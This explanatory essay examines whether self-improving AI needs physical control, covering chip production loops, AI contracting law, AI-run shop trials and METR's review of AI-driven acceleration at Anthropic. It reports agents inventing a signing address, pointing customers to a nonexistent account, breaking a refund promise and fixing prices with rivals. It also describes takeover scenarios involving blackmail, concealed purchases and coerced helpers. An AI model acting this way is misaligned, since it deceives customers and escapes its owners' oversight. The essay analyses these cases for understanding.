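OpenAI paused training because it could not be sure of containing the agents, so the pause is little evidence of what the models need in order to learn. The resumption shows that training of some of the world's most capable models can continue without a live connection, provided that people supply the web's contents and the tools in another form. The press reports do not compare the models' progress before and after the change, so it is unclear whether training works equally well this way. The models still depend on the outside world for their data, since millions of people wrote the pages and OpenAI's staff collected them.

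The change did cause difficulties, mostly for OpenAI's researchers. In August, OpenAI wrote that stricter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". One of its security engineers, quoted anonymously by InfoCom, explained that training uses many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that this step, which is more drastic than keeping the models offline, would bring enough benefit to justify the burden for a company acting alone.

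According to Business Standard, OpenAI intends to block its models' live internet access only until it considers its safeguards adequate, so it may expect some benefit from restoring the connection. One benefit could be current information, because a stored copy of the web goes out of date, but staff can add new pages to the copy without connecting the models to anything.

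## Producing hardware and contracting others to produce it

An AI can receive data and test results as files, but somebody has to manufacture chips and install them in a building with enough electricity. If self-improvement ever requires an AI to take control of something outside its computer, the most likely case is hardware.

### Software, chip design and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought describe three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. They argue that each loop could drive accelerating progress by itself, though the two hardware loops would start more gradually.

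The software loop needs code, tests and existing computers, and chip design needs little more. A chip manufacturer gives its customers a confidential design kit, a set of files describing which structures its machines can print. An AI with this kit and the usual design software can work on a layout, and it can later receive measurements of finished samples as files. Production requires land, machines, purified chemicals, electricity, permits and labour, none of which an AI can receive over a network.

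A better chip design also adds computing power only as fast as factories can make the chips. Suppose the world has a million AI chips and factories add 300,000 a year. After a year with the old design, there are 1.3 million. If the new chips are twice as fast, the total is instead equivalent to 1.6 million old ones, which is only 23% more computing power.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect power to be concentrated in one company or country if an intelligence explosion uses only software, and to be spread across many countries and industries if it uses all three loops. So a single AI or company would probably control a smaller share of the inputs to the loop that reaches furthest into the physical world than of the inputs to the other two.

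### How long one round takes

The loops also differ greatly in speed.

| Step | Typical time | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| New version of an agent program | About 4 hours | Running the tests |
| Retrained model | Weeks to a few months | The training run |
| New chip, up to the start of manufacturing | 18 to 36 months | Design and checking |
| Processing a batch of advanced chips | About 3 months | Hundreds of steps in sequence |
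| New leading-edge factory | 2 to 4 years | Construction and installing machines |
| Grid connection for a large data centre | Up to 7 years in Northern Virginia | New lines and substations |

The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 iterations, an average of about four hours each. The times for chip design and factories are estimates from *Design Conductor 2.0* and *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. In 2024, Dominion Energy, Northern Virginia's main electricity supplier, warned developers of very large data centres about the longest of these waits. In the three years it might take to build a factory, a software loop with a two-month cycle would complete 18 rounds.

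TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020. It started building in 2021, postponed the opening because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and reached volume production in late 2024.

Money and permission can shorten some of these waits. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI got a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis in 122 days. It used an existing factory building and ran gas turbines on site instead of waiting for the grid to supply all the power. The chips already had a design and a manufacturer, so xAI saved time only on the last step, which was housing and powering them.

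Growth can be fast even when each cycle is long, because companies run many projects in parallel. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release a new generation of AI chips every year, which it can do because it develops several generations at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. But each round of a feedback loop takes a full cycle. If a new chip makes AI better at designing chips, the resulting design still takes years to reach a data centre, however many other chips appear in the meantime.

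### How far AI designs chips

AI has contributed to commercial chips for several years, mostly by doing single tasks within a design. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it trains its models on. Outside researchers, including Andrew Kahng and Igor Markov, disputed that AlphaChip beat conventional design software. Google replied that their comparison had left out the system's training on earlier chips. The dispute is over how much AlphaChip improved the chips, not whether it helped to lay them out.

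AlphaEvolve's contribution to a TPU was smaller and easier to check. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Since then, the agents in *Design Conductor 2.0* have designed a complete accelerator.

Even an AI that had designed a perfect chip would depend on many companies and technicians to make it. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and technicians must install and repair it. Other companies supply the silicon and chemicals, and others make the memory that sits beside an AI chip.

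### Production without people

Full control of production would mean doing all this work without human help. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, debate when that might become possible. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run its power plants, repair its machines, mine quartz, and turn the quartz into silicon and then chips. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gives 50 years as his median, and sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

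Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and suspects that poor control software limits their usefulness more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI would make the existing designs far more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because they lack the touch and precision of human hands and would cost too much to maintain. He compares them with the delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere but still haven't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to put 100 million or more humanoid robots into service, even after someone builds one with all the necessary abilities.

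Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. A person might carry parts to a robot bolted to the factory floor, or fix it when it breaks. These tasks are scattered around the world, so if production needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine to do what the machines can't. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, but Lee thinks far more would be needed. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

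Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because workers know things about individual machines that nobody has written down. TSMC's difficulties in Arizona fit this view. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover it by trial and error. She also thinks it possible that very capable AI could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research and developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

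Cotra introduced self-sufficiency to study whether AI could survive human extinction, so every task that still needs people matters. Self-improvement doesn't require AI to take over those tasks as long as people keep doing them. A factory where robots do 99% of the work and paid technicians do 1% produces the same chips as one with no technicians. The AI would need to replace the technicians only if they stopped working, for example by going on strike.

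### Improving alone or through trade

The companies that design the leading AI chips do not own the factories that make them. Nvidia designs its chips and orders them from TSMC. Google does the same with its TPUs, though Cotra describes TSMC as the bottleneck for making them. TSMC buys its machines from ASML, which depends on Zeiss. Chips have improved for decades even though no company controls the entire build process, and Nvidia became the leading supplier without owning production, so designers do not need to own production to keep improving their chips.

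J. Storrs Hall applied this reasoning to AI in *Engineering Utopia* (2008). He argued that a new AI would do badly if it tried to improve its hardware, software and infrastructure by itself, and would do better to specialise in what it does best and buy the rest. Products on the market keep improving because thousands of firms work on them. An AI that made its own memory chips, for example, would have to keep pace with the whole memory industry as well as improve itself.

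Hall's earlier paper, *Self-improving AI* (2007), explains why he doubted that any AI could keep improving alone. He observes that self-improving programs had repeatedly stopped improving, whereas the scientific community seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn. Individual researchers get stuck in their own habits of thought, but others start from different assumptions, and some of them turn out to be right. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also expected hardware to limit early systems. He estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers of 2007 could run a human-level AI, and other users already needed time on them.

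However, a community can exist within one company's data centre. Anthropic's agents shared findings while they worked on their research problem. It is less clear whether copies of one model differ enough to help each other find new approaches when they get stuck. If they don't, the gain from outside researchers would come from their different ideas, which an AI can read without controlling anyone.

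The economist Robin Hanson tested the idea of solitary improvement with an imaginary company. In a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he described UberTool, a firm that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main inventions to itself, using each improved tool to improve the others, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

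Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having become radically more productive. Hanson concludes that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

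Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that AI differs in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's mouse did not change the brains of the people who used it, so in Yudkowsky's earlier terms it allowed only weak self-improvement. Hanson answered that he did not see why AI would accumulate a greater advantage than human teams with tools.

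A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* gives a simpler reason for UberTool to fail. The firm invests too much in productivity and too little in growth, and it is too small to do all the research it needs. The reader suggests that an AI might escape this problem by growing at the same time, for instance by taking over computers on the internet or removing people from its business processes.

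Neither side of the debate supports the claim that an improving AI must take control of its suppliers. If Hanson is right, isolated improvement is slow and an AI gains from trade with others, while if Yudkowsky is right, an AI could improve a great deal before it needed anyone's help. Hanson also says interdependence helps keep one competitor from pulling far ahead, because the winner's gains also enrich its suppliers. An AI that bought chips from TSMC would make TSMC richer and better able to serve the AI's rivals.

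### Physical work by e-mail

Yudkowsky's best-known example of an AI acting in the physical world relies on contractors. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he imagined an AI that has learned to predict how proteins fold. It e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone it found online to mix the deliveries. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. Yudkowsky thought the process might take about a week.

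The AI in this story has only an internet connection and some means of persuasion, so it needs much less access than a factory would require. But its first design has to work without tests on physical samples, whereas chip designers, even with decades of experience, rarely get a first version into production. Suppliers can also refuse orders, and many DNA synthesis companies now screen their orders and customers, partly to stop dangerous requests.

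For a better idea of what contracting involves, suppose the company with the coding agent wants to place an ordinary order for 5,000 chips that the agent designed.

The agent can write the specification, including the layout, the quantity, and the speed and power use required of each chip. It can also compare manufacturers' published prices, write to their sales departments and negotiate a delivery date. But a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other firms) gives its design kit only to an identified customer that can sign a confidentiality agreement. The foundry must also check who will use advanced chips, because the United States restricts their export. The company therefore has to identify itself to the foundry before the agent can complete the design.

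Paying is technically easy for an AI with a bank login or a cryptocurrency wallet. But banks open accounts only for people and registered organisations, so a person or company has to provide the account and can usually freeze or empty it. Cryptocurrency avoids the bank, but few large industrial suppliers would accept it from a buyer they could not identify. A company that lets its AI agent make small purchases would probably still require a manager's signature for a chip order worth millions of dollars.

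Checking a delivery of chips requires physical work as well as software. A technician has to unpack the chips and put one into a test board. The AI agent can then run thousands of tests over a network. If the technician loses a box or connects the wrong board, the agent may not find out for days. An agent with no trusted person at the delivery address has to rely on the supplier's account of what arrived.

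If 1,000 of the chips fail, the agent can collect the evidence and draft a complaint, but it cannot sue, so the company must do that or accept a discount. The foundry's wish to keep a good customer may protect the company more than the threat of a lawsuit does. An AI without a company behind it has neither of these protections on its first order.

Buyers can get around some of these checks, at least for a time, by ordering through an intermediary. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one in a processor from Huawei, which the United States had cut off from such chips. An AI that wanted to conceal its purchases might also use an intermediary, but a supplier that became suspicious could stop selling to it, as TSMC did.

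### Contracts made by software

American law allows software to form a contract, but the contract binds the person or company the software acts for. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also requires the agent's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent in the legal sense and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it.

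Courts elsewhere have reasoned similarly. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange broke its contract by cancelling trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the seller had exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the software, because the program had no knowledge of its own. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline had to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

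These older rules fit programs that follow fixed instructions. An AI agent may agree to terms its owner did not anticipate, and the owner may then dispute that the agent had authority to accept them. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Countries can choose whether to adopt the model law, so the rule may differ between them.

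The law professor Shawn Bayern has pointed out a possible exception. Some American states have very flexible rules for limited liability companies. Bayern argues that a founder could write an operating agreement that makes the company follow an algorithm's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Even if they did, a person would have to create the company first, and a state could change its law to prevent this.

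### Trials of AI-run businesses

AI systems have begun to run small businesses, which gives some evidence of how well they buy and sell. In *Vending-Bench*, a simulation published in February 2025 by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who took the same test. But every model failed badly in some runs. In one, Claude treated the business as closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

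Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the same thing with real customers in Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It could search the web, set prices, talk to customers and ask people at Andon Labs to restock the shelves. It found suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but the shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons.

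A second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. The agent still had trouble with the law. It favored a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price until someone mentioned that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. It also offered a would-be security guard less than California's minimum wage.

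Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* put a version of the system under more pressure in their office. They talked it into giving away its stock, and it also bought a games console and a live fish. One reporter presented forged documents that seemed to show the company's board taking away the powers of a second AI, which was supposed to supervise spending. The agents accepted the documents. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

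Later models have done much better in simulation. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Some of its methods would have caused trouble in a real business. It promised a refund that it never paid, and in a version with competing sellers, it arranged with them to keep prices high.

These results suggest that AI can already choose stock and negotiate prices, but has more difficulty judging whether a counterparty is honest. The trials are weaker evidence on whether an AI could do business independently, because in each real shop people provided the money and the premises, handled the goods and were there to stop the business if it failed. A drinks shop also has much simpler contracts than a chip maker, where one wrong specification can waste tens of millions of dollars.

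### Whose agency a contract extends

When a company's AI drafts an order and a manager signs it, the contract expands what the company can do. The AI has influenced the outcome, but the manager decides whether to buy and the supplier decides whether to sell. If the company gives the AI a budget and lets it sign orders itself, the AI gains autonomy. It also gains agency, since it now makes commitments that change what other people do. Its authority still comes from the company, which can cancel the budget, and the technicians, the bank and the foundry can also refuse to do their part.

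Delegation can create a problem for the AI too. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that can improve only by employing other AIs with specialised goals. To gain resources as fast as possible, it would have to build and switch on an AI that specialises in accumulating power. It might then be unable to control this specialist, just as people might be unable to control an AI, so it could be better off without one. The result depends on the AI being unable to improve itself directly or to give the specialist exactly its own goals. But the same difficulty arises when an AI relies on human contractors, who have their own goals and may know more than it does about the work.

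Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Each worker could still refuse, but few would understand enough of the whole to judge what they were helping to build. Cotra adds that if more automation meant AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number of willing or coerced helpers could be enough for a takeover.

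An AI would be able to act independently of its owners if it controlled money they could not withdraw and had a legal entity or helpers that would act for it against their wishes. It does not need this independence to get better hardware as long as its owners are willing to place the orders, which they have reason to do if they want a better AI.

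## Improvement loops directed by people

The owners of an AI can let it work on its successor while keeping the main decisions for themselves. They choose what the next model should be good at, pay for the chips and decide when that model may start work, while the AI does a growing share of the research. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine such a loop from the inside.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

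METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the analysis.

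The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

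The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Including them affects the result, because someone who saw only the public models could argue, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that scores had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise risen at their old pace.

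METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they explain why it has lasted. The timing fits AI better, because the change began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

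The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. On this reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

People still directed the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR found that AI working on its own did not yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. One researcher said that promising directions had come up because people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In that example, people supply the ideas and recognise the good results, while Claude lets them try all ten with little effort.

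Even so, this may already be recursive self-improvement in the sense that each AI contributes more to the next. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from interviews and informal polls, and a twelvefold gain in productivity is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling. People may exaggerate how much AI helps them. AI may also speed up each person's tasks but not other parts of research, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

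METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that a lack of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training and experiments would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic supplied the compute and data throughout, so the finding does not show what would happen if the company stopped doing so.

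### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which depended on missing evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including the 80%. Publishing this evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

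Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

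The part METR did publish is open to dispute. Bot Mutiny reports that different ways of analysing the AECI scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. The comparison may instead be unfair to Anthropic, if its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

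Some critics accept that progress has sped up but dispute by how much. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord finds that after allowing for that jump, the scores show a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. A forum user's result falls in between. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a version of METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the scores quite well. dprkay acknowledges that METR's analysis rules out a jump alone.

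A different criticism is that AI agents doing research may not have caused the 2025 acceleration in Anthropic's scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. The scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited that change to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores might have sped up in a similar way a year later because it brought the same kind of training, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers, to full scale later than OpenAI did.

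METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. A new training method would raise the pace once and then leave it steady, whereas feedback from AI should keep raising it as the models improve. METR sees some signs that the pace is still rising, but a year of scores from one company is too little to show which explanation is right.

METR's defenders reply that the benchmark scores were never its main evidence. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says they are only the part Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and METR says the redacted material made it take the doubling more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of capability and efficiency gave mixed results on acceleration, checked the claim against public data hoping to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

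Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so his argument does not contradict METR's estimate. But it is a reason to doubt that faster progress on well-specified tasks means equally fast progress on research as a whole.

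The published evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up is fairly good. The evidence that it doubled is weaker, and the evidence that AI caused most of the change is weaker still. Ord's figure would still mean a real acceleration at a company where people set the direction. But if nostalgebraist is right about the cause, the loop may have contributed little to that acceleration.

### Measures of AI's share in research

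Companies publish several measures of AI's contribution to their research, and the simplest counts tend to give the highest numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, and that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

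Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and concluded under several standard economic models that each researcher's output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree. The answer depends on how much of research is coding. For instance, suppose output follows the formula

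output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

where s is the importance of code. If other work stays the same and s is one half, eight times the code raises output by a factor of 2.8. If s is one third, the factor is 2, and if s is one quarter, it is 1.7. A company could therefore report an enormous rise in AI-written code while its research sped up only modestly.

Another Anthropic index comes closer to measuring autonomy. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude can also lead a task it did not choose. For example, if a manager asks Claude to find out why a training run is unstable, Claude may plan and carry out the whole investigation.

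OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The word "intern" fits this division of labour, because an intern may work alone for days on a question that somebody else chose and will judge. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

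An outside test also found that agents were weak at judging results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of other answers to their own questions. Still, the result fits METR's finding that AI helps a great deal with carrying out research before it can be trusted to do all of it. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, the agents that outperformed two researchers had a clear numerical score to aim for. An open research question has no such score, so somebody has to decide whether an answer is worth having.

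### Whether autonomy pays

The AI companies might continue to have people direct the research that AI carries out, or they might find that they gain by letting AI direct more of it. Two writers set out opposing views on this well before the present systems existed.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler defended the first possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or laying out a circuit, with limited time and resources. AI research consists of many such tasks. Some services could propose model designs while others gathered data, trained the models or tested them. Each improvement would go back into the services, so AI technology as a whole would improve at a growing rate without any single system rewriting itself or pursuing a long-term goal.

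Drexler added that people would have much less reason to build a self-modifying agent in such a world. Those who wanted better AI could get it from the automated research process, which would already have the best tools. He claimed that recursive improvement does not need an agent with its own goals. He did not claim that nobody would build agents, or that services would be safe no matter who used them.

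The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI only gives people answers or advice, while an agent AI acts on its own conclusions. Gwern's first argument is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so its owner will lose business to a competitor whose AI acts at once. His second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system will learn more from the same resources if it, rather than people, decides which calculations to run, which data to learn from, which experiments to try and how to design its own parts.

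An example from AI training shows how large this second advantage can be. Suppose an agent has to find the fastest of 1,024 learning speeds at which a training run stays stable, and has enough compute for ten trials. If a person fixes ten evenly spaced trials in advance, the results narrow the answer to about 93 settings. If the agent chooses each trial after seeing the previous result, it can halve the range every time and find the exact setting in ten trials.

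But the agent in this example needs very little freedom. It chooses among 1,024 settings, on chips assigned by somebody else, and stops when it has the answer. A short program with no wider goals could do the same, and Drexler would call it a service. The choices Gwern lists mostly concern an AI's own calculations, training and design, so an AI could make them all on a computer with no outside connection. His second argument is good evidence that autonomy within a task is useful, but it gives much less reason to let the AI choose the task or control the money.

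His economic argument applies more widely, because people take time even when they make only a few decisions. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent on code and experiments and 20 on choosing the question and judging the results. If AI wrote the code and ran the experiments instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could go at most five times as fast. For the project to go twenty times as fast, people would have to cut their part to five hours, either by delegating more of the choices or by spending less time on each one.

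People who spend less time on each choice can lose track of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work. People could then keep the formal right to decide but understand too little of the research to decide well.

The evidence so far supports parts of both views. METR's findings support Drexler on the main point, since Anthropic's research seems to have sped up because AI helped with bounded tasks while people chose the aims. However, Anthropic uses a single general model to write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, rather than a separate narrow service for each step as Drexler described, and the model decides many of the steps by itself. The rise in the share of work that Claude leads also suggests that companies find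 it useful to hand over longer tasks, as Gwern expected. Nobody has shown that a company gains by letting an AI set its own research goals.

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, propose making human involvement a goal in itself in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They want developers to train AI specifically to do research with people, from finding the problem to running the experiments, and to measure how well it collaborates. The people would become better researchers along with the AI. Weston and Foerster expect this to be safer than trying to remove people from the process, and faster, because fully autonomous research may take a long time to achieve.

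Anthropic's experience makes the claim about speed plausible for now. Researchers who could test ten ideas at once found directions they might otherwise have missed, and the agents that worked on research papers lacked judgement that the papers' authors had. But no study has compared a mixed team with autonomous agents on the same research and the same budget. The mixed team's advantage may also be temporary. As the rest of the work gets faster, the delay people cause takes up a larger share of the total time, as in the 100-hour project. If people contribute mainly by recognising which results matter, the advantage will end once AI can do that as well, and the case for keeping people involved would then have to rest on safety.

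### Deciding which loops need safeguards

If a loop can speed up while people direct it, its autonomy is an unreliable sign of how much caution it needs. On the five-level scale that Duan and colleagues published in September 2026, the *Hyperagents* system would rank near the top because it rewrites its own procedure for making improvements. Anthropic's research would rank lower because people still choose its direction. Yet *Hyperagents* was a small experiment in isolated containers, while Anthropic's loop produces some of the most capable models in the world.

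METR (2026) had raised a related objection in May, when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report. It wrote that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, covers both cases. Zinner explains that Anthropic can reach the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would have taken two without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A loop directed by people can reach the threshold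 in the second way even if no model could replace a single employee.

It was hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

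On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In an earlier version of the filing, the company had admitted that in the past it had identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A rule based on benchmark scores also detects acceleration late, because the research behind a model is finished before anyone can test the model. Using forecasts can trigger the rule sooner, but outsiders cannot check the result unless the company publishes them. Anthropic has not said which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects.

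Under the policy, Anthropic's plan for this threshold is a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans much stronger protection against theft of its models.

In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give another reason for early safeguards. They note that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But AI systems that do research inside a company already have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, as a trusted employee would. An attacker who controlled one could subtly influence the models it helps to build. This danger depends on what the system can access, so it exists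 even if people approve every project the system works on.

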